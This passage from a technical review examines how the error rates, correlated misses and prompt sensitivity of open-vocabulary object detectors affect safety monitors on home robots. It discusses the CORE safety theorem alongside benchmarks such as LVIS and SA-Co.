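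A detector that makes two errors at once can be worse than no detector. Suppose a robot is carrying a glass of water along a clear path across a table. The detector falsely detects a candle, so the robot moves its arm sideways, over a laptop that the detector has missed. A monitor that used only geometry would have kept the arm on its original path, away from the laptop.

An unsafe region can also appear where the robot already is. A filter can keep a robot inside a safe set only if the robot starts there, and CORE's guarantee assumes that no update will suddenly make the robot's current position unsafe. A false detection, or a late correct one, can break this assumption. Kim, Chen and colleagues warn that when several safety checks each apply their strictest limit, the robot may have no permitted motion left.

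### How often false alarms occur

Suppose a robot runs 50 prompts on ten frames a second, and each prompt has a 0.001 chance of a false detection in each frame:

$$50 \times 10 \times 0.001 = 0.5 \text{ false detections per second}$$

A false detection every two seconds adds up to 3,600 in two hours of work. To reduce that to one, the false-detection rate would have to be about one in 3.6 million. Running the detector less often helps only a little. At one update every 0.54 seconds, the speed that Pätzold and colleagues measured, it would still make a false detection about every 11 seconds.

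If the failure set only grows, these errors accumulate. Suppose each false detection blocks a patch 30 centimetres square in a room with 20 square metres of floor. After ten minutes there would be 300 patches, which, if scattered at random, would leave only about a quarter of the floor free.

When a hazard is rare, most alarms are false. If a hair straightener is in view in one frame out of 10,000 and the detector has a recall of 0.8 and a false-detection rate of 0.001, only about 7% of its detections are correct. A resident who was alerted each time would probably soon ignore the alerts, including the correct ones.

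A common remedy is to require detections in more than one frame before acting. If false detections were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce false alarms from one every two seconds to about one every 33 minutes. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives a stricter example, which requires a correct label in at least four frames out of five. But these requirements increase misses. With independent errors and a recall of 0.8, a real object passes the four-out-of-five test only 74% of the time. A rule that requires at least one detection in five frames would catch it 99.97% of the time.

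False detections are not independent from frame to frame. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows a detector reporting a car beside a road where there was only a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles. The error lasted for several frames, until the viewpoint changed. In the paper's simplified calculation, a tracker that treats four such weak reports as independent evidence calculates a 99.8% probability that the car exists.

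A soap dish that looks like a candle in one frame will probably look like one in the next. If every false detection lasted 20 frames, the average of 0.5 false frames per second would come as one two-second alarm every 40 seconds. That is easier to live with, but the two-frame test would remove hardly any of the alarm time.

### Misses that repeat

Repeated misses are more dangerous. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.8 in each frame and the robot sees a hair straightener in five frames before putting down a towel. If misses are independent, the chance of missing it in all five is

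$$0.2^5 = 0.00032$$

or about one in 3,000. Now suppose that one straightener in ten is never detectable, perhaps because it is black and lies on a black shelf. For the overall recall to stay at 0.8, the detector must find the other nine in 8/9 of frames. The chance of five misses becomes

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^5 \approx 0.10$$

which is about 300 times higher. A test on separate photographs would give both detectors the same recall. Only repeated views of the same objects can tell them apart.

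More frames do not help with an object the detector cannot detect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* describes a car whose tracker drops a stopped vehicle after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash.

The probability that a detector with a recall of 0.8 misses an object fourteen times in a row is less than one in a billion, provided the misses are independent. If one object in ten is undetectable, that probability stays at 0.10.

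Whether misses repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for arguing that a self-driving car's perception is safe enough. In its example, errors caused by rain can be treated as independent because the drops differ from frame to frame, but a car whose reflective paint confuses the sensor will keep confusing it. The method therefore estimates the chance of a dangerous run of errors separately for each condition and weights each estimate by how often the condition occurs. The calculation above does this with two conditions, detectable and undetectable.

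*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts a miss as hazardous only if the object is in the region that matters for the manoeuvre. Salay and colleagues multiply the probability that the dangerous situation arises, the probability that the errors occur in it, and the probability that those errors then lead to a crash. As an invented example in a home, suppose that a hot straightener is on the shelf in one towel delivery out of 100, and that a missed straightener ends up under the towel half the time. The robot then covers a hot straightener once in 625,000 deliveries if misses are independent, but once in 2,000 if one straightener in ten is undetectable.

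A tracker that wrongly assumes missed detections are independent can also delete a real hazard. In an example from Motro and Ghosh, a tracker assigns a 99.9% probability that a car exists, and the detector then misses the car in three frames. If the tracker treats each miss as an independent event with a 5% chance, the probability falls to 11%. If it allows for periods when the car is undetectable, the probability is still 87.5%. A safety monitor whose tracker assumed independence would probably remove the car's region while the car was still there.

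Motro and Ghosh tested both corrections on recorded drives containing 281 vehicles. Allowing for persistent misses raised a standard tracking score by only 0.2 to 1.3 points, on a scale with a maximum of 100. Allowing for persistent false detections raised it by 5 to 14 points. Persistent misses can still cause harm despite the small gain, because a tracker cannot recover an object that the detector never finds.

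Real detectors also make intermittent errors. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, keeps a confidently detected object for up to two frames after the detector loses it. Keeping objects for five or eight frames lowered accuracy, because old boxes stayed after the objects had moved. An old box is mostly a nuisance for a rule that adds a region, but it could cause a rule that relaxes when an object is detected to let the robot drive where the floor is no longer clear.

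Open-vocabulary labels can also be unstable. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) reports that one open-vocabulary model changed its label at 26% of matching points between sampled frames of drone footage, even after correction for the drone's movement. Indoor rates may be quite different, but the result is a reason not to assume that a home robot's labels will stay the same between frames.

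A robot cannot measure its own misses while it works because it has no record of what is there, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out. It can compare frames over time, which reveals an object that is detected intermittently but not one that is never detected. It can also run a second detector. Two detectors with a recall of 0.8 would both miss an object 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but about 11% of the time if both always missed the same 10% of objects and their other errors were independent. Kim, Chen and colleagues note that models from different companies may share training data, and so may make the same errors. Looking from a different angle is probably a better check than taking another frame from the same place.

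### The CORE safety theorem

Ravichandran and colleagues tried to turn error rates like these into a guarantee. Their theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that a robot will ever enter an unsafe region it has not detected. It uses a *detection-probability function*, $\underline{m}(r)$, a cautious estimate of the chance that one new observation will reveal an unsafe region at distance $r$. After $k$ independent observations, the chance that the region is still undetected is $(1-\underline{m}(r))^k$.

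The robot must begin with no unsafe region within some distance $R$, the initial safe radius. From then on, the proof follows a danger score based on the distance $r$ to the nearest undetected unsafe region:

$$D = \frac{c}{r + \ell}$$

The constants $c$ and $\ell$ are positive numbers that the designer chooses. The score rises as the robot gets closer and reaches $c/\ell$ at the edge of the region. Moving forward tends to raise the expected score, while new observations lower it, because a hazard nearby would probably have shown up. The robot has to observe often enough, or drive slowly enough, to keep the expected score at or below

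$$\frac{c(\delta - \gamma)}{\ell}$$

where $\delta$ is the total risk allowed and $\gamma$ is a share set aside for situations in which the detection estimate is wrong, such as hazards that the system cannot recognise at all.

The last step uses Ville's inequality, a result about quantities that are never negative and do not grow on average. A gambler who starts a fair game with £10 and cannot go into debt has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching £100. Similarly, if the robot keeps the expected score at a fraction $\delta-\gamma$ of its value at the edge, the chance of ever reaching the edge is at most $\delta-\gamma$. With the reserved share $\gamma$ added back, the total risk is at most $\delta$ for the whole run, however long it is.

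Ravichandran and colleagues report a certificate at $\delta = 0.1$, which means at least 90% of runs should be safe. They assume a top speed of 0.35 metres per second and about three seconds per observation, so the robot gets three observations in four metres. They tested their vision-language model on 100 images to estimate the detection probability. It identified the unsafe regions correctly in 85% of cases, and they lowered this to 75% to allow for sampling error. Salay and colleagues' formula for sampling error gives almost the same figure, 76%, at 99% confidence.

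The weak point is $\gamma$. The main text of the paper sets aside a third of the risk for undetectable cases, but the calculation in the appendix sets aside none. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that this assumption is "not conservative". They write that the guarantee would fall from 90% of runs to 75% if the 25% of failures were all in situations that the model could never recognise. The 100 images cannot show which figure is closer to the truth unless they include repeated views of the same hazards. If one situation in ten were undetectable, those situations alone would use up the whole 10% allowance.

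The timing is also optimistic. In the paper's own measurements, the vision-language model alone took an average of 4.37 seconds. At that speed, only two answers would arrive while the robot covered four metres. In simulation, CORE prevented 28 of 30 unsafe runs (93%), which is consistent with the certificate, but 30 runs are too few to confirm a 90% guarantee.

The theorem covers only missed hazards. It does not limit how often false detections block the robot, or cover a hazard that the system recognises but puts in the wrong place. The calibration measured whether the vision-language model named a hazard, not whether SAM 3 then found it, so the real chance of detection is probably below the estimate. Ravichandran and colleagues leave changing scenes to future work, so the theorem does not cover a child who walks in after the robot has looked.

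The numbers also do not carry over easily to a home. The 100 images came from the researchers' own test settings, which included a warehouse, a hospital and a laboratory but no home interior. The certificate uses an initial safe radius of four metres, more than the length of many bathrooms and kitchens. CORE also discards measurements of anything less than three metres away, because nearby obstacles block too much of the camera's view. A robot in a small bathroom could therefore have a hair straightener in full view of its camera and never add it to the map.

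## Benchmark tests of finding uncommon objects in cluttered rooms

The recall of 0.8 in the examples above was invented. Real figures come from benchmarks, which are collections of images in which people have marked the objects to be found. Detectors have improved greatly on these tests since 2023, but they still find large, distinctive objects more reliably than small, unusual or partly hidden ones. None of the benchmarks measures how often a detector misses a particular hazard, such as a hair straightener, in ordinary homes at the threshold the robot will use, which is the figure a robot's makers most need.

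### Rare classes in LVIS

LVIS, which has 1,203 categories, is the usual test for uncommon objects. According to *MosaicFusion* (2023), 405 "frequent" categories each appear in more than 100 of the 100,000 training images, 461 "common" categories appear in 11 to 100, and 337 "rare" categories appear in ten or fewer. Developers often train a detector without the labels for rare categories and then test it on those categories.

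In *LVIS* (2019), each category has one set of photographs in which annotators marked every example and another in which they confirmed that there were none, because marking every category in every photograph would take too much work. Scoring for a category ignores photographs outside its two sets, so a false report of a hair dryer in one of those photographs does not lower the detector's score.

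Older detectors did much worse on rare categories than on frequent ones. *VL-SAM-V3* (2026) reports that, on a subset of LVIS, the smaller Grounding DINO had an average precision of 32.7 for frequent categories and 18.1 for rare ones. The paper's own system combines LLMDet with a vision-language model that proposes the object names to look for. Its best version scores 44.8 over all categories and 41.9 on rare ones. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in size and in how they get the object names, but rare LVIS categories are no longer an obvious weak point.

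However, "rare" here means rare in LVIS's photographs. Developers now train detectors on millions of other images, where the same objects may be common, so a good score on the rare categories does not show how well a detector finds objects new to it.

### What average precision leaves out

To compute average precision (AP) for one category, a tester sorts the detector's reports by score, lowers the score threshold one report at a time, and records the precision and recall at each step. AP is roughly the mean precision across all recall levels. On LVIS, the tester repeats this for ten overlap requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95, and averages the results over all requirements and categories.

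A safety monitor runs at one score threshold, and its makers need to know about the hazard it detects worst. Suppose a detector scores every real candle 0.3 and everything else 0.1 or less. Its average precision (AP) for candles can be 100, because AP depends only on the order of the scores, but a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would miss every candle.

AP can also make a detector look worse than it is. If a detector finds every knife but its boxes overlap the true ones by only 0.62, they meet three of the ten overlap thresholds and the AP is at most 30. These boxes could still be accurate enough to check that knives are at least a metre away from children.

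Averaging over categories hides the worst ones. Gladkova, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OV3D-Bench*, rescored one detector's results on a collection of indoor images using ten categories at a time. The AP was 8.8 over all 82 categories, 38.9 for the best ten and 0.0 for the worst ten. A home robot's safety vocabulary is also a small subset of categories, which its makers will have chosen because the objects are dangerous, whether or not they are easy to detect.

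Even a separate score for each rare category would not help much. LVIS has 19,800 validation images, about a fifth as many as for training. If a category is equally rare in both sets, it will appear in about two validation images at most, and a single miss could halve its recall. To show with 95% confidence that a detector finds more than 95% of hair straighteners, a tester would need to try it on 59 different ones without a miss, since $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$.

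### How SA-Co scores a detector

Carion and colleagues had similar objections to AP. They note that when a test has tens of thousands of names, most appear only once, so the average is mostly noise. AP also doesn't show whether a detector's scores are usable at a fixed threshold. They therefore built a benchmark, SA-Co (Segment Anything with Concepts), alongside SAM 3. It has 207,000 different phrases and about 121,000 images and videos, and it counts only detections that score above 0.5.

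The main part, SA-Co/Gold, pairs images with phrases such as "bunk bed" or "kettlebell". In 84% of the pairs, the named thing is not in the image. For the other 16%, a detector gets an F1 score for its outlines:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct outlines, $FP$ the number of false ones and $FN$ the number of missed objects. As with AP on LVIS, the benchmark averages the result over ten overlap thresholds, so loose outlines lower the score.

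A separate score covers whether the detector reports anything at all when it should. It uses all the pairs and counts each one as right or wrong, wherever in the image the outlines are. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

In this formula, the symbols are counts of pairs instead of outlines, and $TN$ is the number of pairs where the object is absent and the detector correctly reports nothing. The combined score is $100 \times F_1 \times \text{MCC}$.

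| SA-Co/Gold | Combined score | F1 for outlines (%) | MCC for presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (estimate) | 72.8 | 77.0 | 0.94 |
| SAM 3 | 54.1 | 66.1 | 0.82 |
| OWLv2, partly trained on LVIS | 24.6 | 42.0 | 0.57 |
| OWLv2 | 17.3 | 36.8 | 0.46 |
| Grounding DINO, smaller version | 3.3 | 16.2 | 0.15 |

SAM 3 scores more than twice as high as any older detector in the comparison and about three-quarters as high as humans. Some of the remaining gap comes from ambiguous phrases, which people also interpret differently. Three annotators marked each object independently, and both the human and SAM 3 scores use the best-matching comparison. When Carion and colleagues instead compared two randomly chosen annotators on part of the data, the human score fell from 76.2 to 55.5.

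The older detectors were at some disadvantage. SAM 3's training images come from many of the same sources as the test images, and its main training data lacked only 7% of the phrases in SA-Co/Gold. The benchmark therefore mostly tests SAM 3 on familiar phrases with new pictures. Carion and colleagues also set the older detectors' thresholds using LVIS, and those thresholds may not suit SA-Co.

In this comparison, AP is a poor predictor of performance at a fixed threshold. LLMDet has a higher box AP on LVIS than the ordinary OWLv2, 42.0 against 35.2, but it scores lower on SA-Co/Gold, which uses a fixed threshold, 6.8 against 16.9.

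### SA-Co results closest to a home

SAM 3's scores vary widely with the type of image. In SA-Co/Silver, another part of the benchmark, it scores 70.1 on GeoDE, a set of photographs of common objects taken by people around the world. It scores 45.6 on images from DROID, a collection of robot-arm recordings, and 38.6 on Ego4D, which contains video from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. The better OWLv2 model scores 27.6, 11.1 and 7.6 on the same three sets.

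A home robot's camera will probably produce images more like those in DROID and Ego4D than the carefully framed photographs in GeoDE. On Ego4D, SAM 3's F1 for outlines is 62.6%, close to its SA-Co/Silver average of 65.2%. Its MCC drops more, from an average of 0.76 to 0.62. This suggests that the main added difficulty in Ego4D footage is deciding whether the named object is present, which a safety monitor has to get right first.

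Crowding alone does not explain the lower scores. SAM 3 scores 61.1 on SA-Co/Gold's set of very crowded scenes, above its overall average. Its lowest score in SA-Co/Gold, 42.5, is on a set of about 1,000 less common names that a language model judged recognisable to non-experts. Human annotators score 71.6 on these names.

None of these scores can be converted into a miss rate. Suppose two detectors each process 1,000 image-phrase pairs, and the named thing is present in 156 of them, about the same share as in SA-Co/Gold. The counts are invented:

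| Detector | Present and found | Present but missed | Absent but reported | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 148 | 8 | 46 | 0.82 |
| B | 114 | 42 | 3 | 0.82 |

Detectors A and B both have the same MCC as SAM 3, but A misses 5% of the objects and B misses 27%. A is much better for a rule that keeps towels away from hair straighteners, while B may be better for a rule that allows a robot to hand over medicine when it detects an adult. Publishing the four counts for each phrase would let robot makers choose between the detectors.

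### Terms outside the training data

Carion and colleagues state that SAM 3 struggles with specialised terms that its training did not cover, such as aircraft types and medical terms, especially in unusual images such as thermal ones. Its large advantage on SA-Co disappears on the more specialised terms in Roboflow100-VL, a group of 100 varied detection datasets. Without extra training, SAM 3 has an AP of 15.2 there, slightly below the 15.7 of the smaller Grounding DINO.

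An experiment with food names suggests that when a detector lacks training on specific objects, its ability to recognise whether they are present suffers more than its ability to outline them. Carion and colleagues trained two copies of a lighter version of SAM 3 on public datasets. They added machine-labelled images that did not focus on food for one, and carefully checked images that included many specific foods for the other. On terms such as "kefir" and "pastille", the model without the food images had an MCC, which measures recognition of whether an object is present, of 0.51, against 0.77 for the other. The difference was only 0.07 on everyday phrases that both training sets covered, so better labels alone do not explain the gap. F1 for outlining the foods fell less steeply, from 68.9% to 59.6%.

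The four million phrases in SAM 3's main training data probably include the name of a common appliance such as a hair straightener, but might not include that of a new kind of kitchen gadget. Extra training can help: with only ten examples for each class, it raised SAM 3's AP on Roboflow100-VL from 15.2 to 36.5. Carion and colleagues also improved a model's performance on unfamiliar foods by training it on images labelled entirely by other models. A manufacturer could do the same for a list of household hazards.

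### Small objects in dense rooms

*OCH3R* (2026), which introduces a method for reconstructing scenes, notes that existing indoor benchmarks mostly cover room layout and large furniture, and include few of the cups, tools and containers that people handle. Many household hazards are about the size of these smaller objects, so the benchmarks are less useful for safety than their indoor setting suggests.

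Some of the clearest recall figures for SAM 3 come from driving scenes. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) tests it on 134,565 labelled objects. An object counts as found if SAM 3 outlines it with a score of at least 0.2 and an overlap of at least 0.25. SAM 3 found 93.5% of buses and 90.6% of cars, but did worse on small or rare categories. The test also counts objects that SAM 3 outlined but misnamed, which separates naming errors from complete misses. The same test on kitchen and bathroom objects would be useful to robot makers.

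Gladkova and colleagues did measure recall indoors, but for a harder task. They tested detectors that take a single photograph and predict where each object is in three dimensions. An object counted as found if any predicted box shared at least 0.15 of the combined volume, whatever name the detector gave it. For four of the detectors, the best results on each collection were:

| Image collection | Categories | Best recall, ignoring names | Best AP, with names |
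|---|---|---|---|
| SUN RGB-D | 83 | 64% | 8.8 |
| ARKitScenes | 15 | 39% | 28.3 |
| ScanNet-200 | 196 | 39% | 2.9 |
| Hypersim | 29 | 13% | 7.0 |

ScanNet-200's categories, such as hair dryer and soap dispenser, come closest to a list of household objects. Gladkova and colleagues attribute the low recall on ScanNet-200 and Hypersim to rooms crowded with small, partly hidden objects.

The results only partly support the conclusion that detectors locate objects well and that naming is the main problem. Detectors trained on one indoor collection and tested on another lost much more AP than recall, which suggests that naming transfers badly. But in the densest rooms, most objects had no adequate box under any name. AP here also averages over overlap requirements of up to 0.5, so the gap between recall and AP includes some position errors.

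These figures are not miss rates for a robot with a depth camera, because a detector may have detected an object in the photograph but estimated its distance incorrectly, an error that a depth measurement could correct.

When detectors located an object but misnamed it, 85% of the wrong names came from the same broad group, such as seating or storage. Calling a set of shelves a cabinet would rarely matter to a safety rule. But in one of the paper's examples, a fireplace was labelled as a television because the shapes are similar, and a robot that did this would not apply its rule about fireplaces.

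Two other studies used everyday indoor objects. *Vague2Detect* (2026) includes about 1,000 images of household objects, on which the detector YOLO-World was right only 29% of the time, but the prompts were deliberately vague, so this result does not measure how well it would find the same objects by name. *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026) reports a laboratory test in which a robot's mapping system found 35 of 44 listed objects. Most of the nine it missed were small or thin.

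### Objects behind other objects

When a target is hidden from the camera, a detector can report something else in its place. Yuanzhi He (2026), in *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, tested this in simulation by placing 3 to 12 food items between a camera and a target, such as a soup can, with 75 scenes for each number of items. The simulator recorded how much of the target remained visible.

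The target was visible in every scene with three items in front of it, but in only 12% of scenes with twelve. Grounding DINO's average score stayed at about 0.40 throughout, and with twelve items it still reported the target in 92% of scenes. None of these reports overlapped the target when it was hidden, because the detector had found similar objects nearby. Even when the target was in full view, only 29% of the reports were in the right place, so many errors came from confusing similar items rather than from hidden targets.

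OWLv2's average score fell from 0.12 to 0.04 as the target disappeared. SAM 3's presence score was no better than chance at telling scenes with a hidden target from those with a visible one. This is partly due to its design, since another can of soup anywhere in the image would justify a high score.

In a kitchen with one knife on the counter and another behind a cereal box, a robot could correctly report "knife" but protect only the space around the first. The robot would still pass a benchmark that checks only whether an object is present. In the simulated scenes, the best of 24 camera viewpoints showed the target every time, so moving the camera solved the visibility problem.

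The simulated images were only 224 by 224 pixels, and the items were packed unusually closely. But a test on real video gave a similar result. In frames where most of the tracked object was hidden, a detector still reported that object's category 99% of the time, and 94% of those reports were for something else.

### Visible objects that detectors miss

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched the internet for images that lead vision-language models to report absent objects. They used OWLv2 to discard images that contained the object, with a low threshold of 0.1 so that it would miss as few as possible. They then checked ten of the remaining images by hand for each of 380 objects.

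The object was actually present in 5.2% of these images, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. Most of the errors came from a few categories. OWLv2 missed clearly visible pots and faucets. It did not recognise plush or cartoon mice as mice, or coloured eggs as eggs. It also missed mountain bikes that were very small in the picture.

The 5.2% is the share of images that contained the object among those OWLv2 had classified as free of it, and the search had favoured images with low detector scores. It is not OWLv2's miss rate, which would require the total number of images that contained the object. The individual cases are more informative than the percentage. A robot's makers might test the prompt "pot" on steel saucepans and assume that it also works for a bright enamel one. Newer detectors may handle these objects better, but the coloured eggs are a good reason to test each hazard in several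 colours and materials.

An object's position in the image can affect detection too. Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, tested detectors on photographs of objects lying on roads. With the prompt "object" and a threshold of 0.1, Grounding DINO missed 25 of 179 real objects, or 14%. It also made 1,888 false detections, about ten per image, although some of these were probably real but unlabelled objects.

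Mütze and colleagues then used an image generator to replace the real objects with invented ones, most of them strange combinations of randomly chosen nouns. Grounding DINO missed 16% of the invented objects. The misses clustered in certain scenes, regardless of which object the generator had added. The same scenes caused misses of the real objects too, but to a lesser extent.

The researchers made 2,000 versions of each of several scenes, placing a generated object at a different random spot on the road each time, and mapped where Grounding DINO missed the objects. It missed nearly all of them in some parts of an image and none in others. The misses still clustered when every object was a robot. The areas with misses changed with the scene, the prompt and the detector, so there was no fixed part of the image to avoid.

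If this also happens indoors, it would help cause the repeated misses described earlier. A robot waiting in front of a bathroom shelf could miss the same straightener in every frame because of where it appears in the picture, then find it after moving half a metre.

The result may not carry over to homes, for several reasons. The photographs show open roads, where objects lie on a flat surface at varying distances, whereas indoor objects are closer and stand on shelves among other things. The prompts were general phrases such as "object on the street" rather than the names of objects. The generated objects were often unrealistic, and the generator may have drawn them less convincingly in some places than in others, which would also produce clusters of misses. A simple test at home would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could put a real hair straightener in fifty places in a bathroom,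 photograph it in each place from where the robot would stand, and record where the detector misses it.

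## Controlled tests of wording and of objects that are absent

Benchmarks usually give each object one official name. A resident who types a rule may use another name or name something that is not in the room. Researchers have studied both cases by keeping the images the same and changing the prompt.

### Different names for the same object

*LexiDet-OVD* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) tests OWL-ViT on one photograph of a person at a food truck. The detector draws the same box around the person for both prompts, but scores it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". With a threshold of 0.1, it detects the person when the prompt is "person" and misses them when it is "human".

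The full test covered four detectors, 800 photographs from COCO and 1,000 from LVIS, with 30 classes in each set. Each class had several wordings that should mean the same thing, such as "bicycle", "bike", "bicycles" and "a photo of a bicycle". The detectors looked for a class only in images that contained it. The table shows average precision (AP) with the best and worst wording for each class, averaged over the classes:

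| Detector | COCO, best | COCO, worst | Gap | LVIS, best | LVIS, worst | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, smaller version | 83.8 | 60.4 | 23.4 | 64.9 | 35.0 | 29.9 |
| OWL-ViT | 67.7 | 47.9 | 19.8 | 44.5 | 32.3 | 12.2 |
| YOLO-World | 78.9 | 72.3 | 6.6 | 55.6 | 42.7 | 13.0 |
| OWLv2 | 80.2 | 74.8 | 5.3 | 73.8 | 68.7 | 5.1 |

These gaps are between the best and worst wordings. Two wordings picked at random differed on average by 9.5 points on COCO and 16.8 on LVIS for Grounding DINO, and by under 3 points on both for OWLv2. Some of the wordings may not have been equivalent, because two people who checked them agreed on their meaning no more often than chance. Keeping only the wordings that both people accepted cut OWL-ViT's best-to-worst gap on COCO from 19.8 to 7.7, but Grounding DINO's stayed at 22.4.

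An average over classes can hide large gaps for the objects in a safety rule. Grounding DINO's gap for "person" was 38 points, measured on 481 images with 1,952 people. Even OWLv2 had a gap of 24 points for "laptop", though this comes from only 50 laptops.

Wording mostly affected whether a detector found an object, not where it drew the box. Of the LVIS objects that YOLO-World found with at least one of two wordings, it found only 74% with both. When both wordings worked, the boxes were almost identical.

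No phrasing worked best for every detector. On LVIS, putting "a photo of a" before the object's name lowered Grounding DINO's AP from 62.3 to 35.5 but raised OWL-ViT's from 39.5 to 43.9. An engineer who replaces one detector with another therefore has to test the prompts again.

Comparing the text embeddings of two phrases is not a reliable substitute for a controlled test of wording. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (Deka, Sethi and Ali, 2026), CLIP chose the person who best matched each phrase in 263 photographs. The embeddings of "a person" and "a human" had a cosine similarity of 0.94, but the two phrases selected different people in 17% of the images. The 17% is not a miss rate for a rule that protects everyone in view, because CLIP had to choose one person per image, while such a rule needs a box around each person.

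A detector may also apply a familiar word to fewer objects than a resident expects. Augustin and colleagues found that OWLv2's results for "car" left out trucks and vans. A rule about knives might similarly miss a box cutter. Vague words can cover more than the resident expects, and in robot experiments vague commands have enlarged the zone that a robot had to avoid.

### Vague prompts on the street and descriptive prompts on a robot

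A robot's makers might hope to avoid choosing names by using a general word such as "obstacle". In the street-scene study described earlier, Mütze and colleagues compared five general prompts on the same 179 real objects, with a threshold of 0.1. The numbers of objects missed were:

| Prompt | MDETR | OmDet | Grounding DINO | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 38 | 27 | 25 | 157 |
| "object", "animal" and "person" together | 19 | 15 | 12 | 95 |
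| "object on the street" | 18 | 53 | 17 | 46 |
| "obstacle on the street" | 75 | 25 | 61 | 170 |
| "something on the street" | 59 | 140 | 79 | 139 |

"Obstacle" is the natural word for a safety engineer to use, but three of the four detectors did much worse with it than with "object". Changing "object on the street" to "obstacle on the street" raised Grounding DINO's miss rate from 9% to 34% and YOLO-World's from 26% to 95%, but roughly halved OmDet's.

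The choice of prompt also depends on how the robot uses the scores. Adding "animal" and "person" to the prompt "object" cut Grounding DINO's misses from 25 to 12 but raised its false detections from 1,888 to 2,540. The area under its precision-recall curve, a measure similar to AP with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.65 to 0.17, so an engineer who compared prompts only by that measure would reject the one with the fewest misses.

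Early robot experiments relied on people to find good wordings. For the 2023 Google robot, Stone and colleagues wrote phrases for OWL-ViT that gave an object's colour, size and shape, such as "An image of a small blue elephant toy", and used one score threshold for every object. They report that most phrases worked on the first attempt. However, they had the objects in front of them, while a safety rule may have to cover a hair straightener that its author has never seen.

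### The other words in the prompt

Grounding DINO's score for one name can depend on the other names in the prompt. In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by testing the larger Grounding DINO on eight COCO classes in 5,000 images, first with all 80 class names in the prompt and then with only the eight. The shorter prompt lowered AP for those eight classes by 16.2 points, to 55.8.

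Many of the added errors came from objects that the short list did not name. In one picture, the detector reported a vase as a bowl because the prompt included "bowl" but not "vase". With the short prompt and a low threshold of 0.05, the detector gave listed names to 52% of unlisted objects. This share fell to 10% when Zhang and colleagues added up to eight names suggested by CLIP for each picture, without letting the detector report those names.

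The added names help by changing what the detector computes about each region. A candidate region takes a weighted average, $A$, of what the prompt's words contribute. If new words take a share $m$ of the weight, the average becomes

$$A' = (1-m)A + m\bar{A}$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the new words' own average contribution. The share $m$ sets the size of the change, but the score for "bowl" falls only if $\bar{A}$ favours "bowl" less than $A$ did. "Vase" can therefore correct the error, while a meaningless filler with the same share may not. Adding names of things in the picture recovered 12.4 points, but adding the same number of absent things recovered little.

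For a robot with Grounding DINO, a prompt that lists only hazards is therefore a poor choice. The robot's makers could add names of harmless things likely to be in the room and ignore any reports of them. Extra names made classifiers worse in the test by Miller and colleagues described earlier, but there the extra names were possible answers. The makers would still need to choose the added names carefully. Zhang and colleagues found that a name closely related to a listed one can lower the score of a real example, so their method, NoM, removes synonyms, parts, and broader or narrower terms. NoM recovered 79% of the lost AP for Grounding DINO and 66% for LLMDet.

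Unlisted names do not affect OWLv2's or WeDetect's image features, but these detectors can still confuse one object with another.

Detectors often apply the label "person" to things that are not people. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) tested detectors on 4,400 forest images with no people in them. With "person" as the only prompt, 63–79% of the false detections by Grounding DINO, OmDet-Turbo and a retrained OWLv2 overlapped people's belongings. A home robot that mistakes a coat for a person does no harm by keeping a knife away from it, but it should not act on the same mistake when handing over medicine.

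### Attributes, long descriptions and negation

Many hazards depend on an object's state, such as whether a pan is hot, a glass is broken or a mug is full. An ordinary camera cannot measure heat or see into an opaque mug from the side, so no wording will make "hot pan" or "full mug" reliable in those cases. Visible attributes are also difficult. On SA-Co/Gold's set of phrases with attributes, SAM 3 outlines objects about as well as it does anywhere in the benchmark, with an F1 of 71% against 84% for people. But its MCC, which measures how well it decides whether the described object is present, is only 0.76, while Carion and colleagues estimate 0.95 for people. One likely reason is that the model finds the right kind of object but gives too little weight to the adjective.

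Thakur and Singhal's test also included prompts with attributes, such as "small bicycle". Most detectors scored almost as well on these as on the plain names. However, the test counted every bicycle as correct, so a detector could ignore "small" without lowering its score, and the result does not show that the detectors understood the word.

Missing parts are a closer match for "broken". *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) has 452 pairs of images, each an original and a copy with an essential part of an object edited out. OWLv2, Grounding DINO and YOLOE, another open-vocabulary detector, searched both images for the part by name. Their scores separated the originals from the edited copies with an AUROC of 0.64 or less. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen original scores higher than a randomly chosen edited copy, so guessing gives 0.5.) This is a serious problem for rules that lift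 a restriction when the detector finds something. For example, a robot told to start a fan only if its guard is on could start one with no guard.

Adding detail to a prompt can create new errors. In an example from *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025), the prompt described a packet of dried fruit at length, including its shape, colour and lettering. The detector, ViLD, drew separate boxes for individual words. A prompt such as "hair straightener with its cord plugged into a socket" might likewise produce boxes around any cord or socket.

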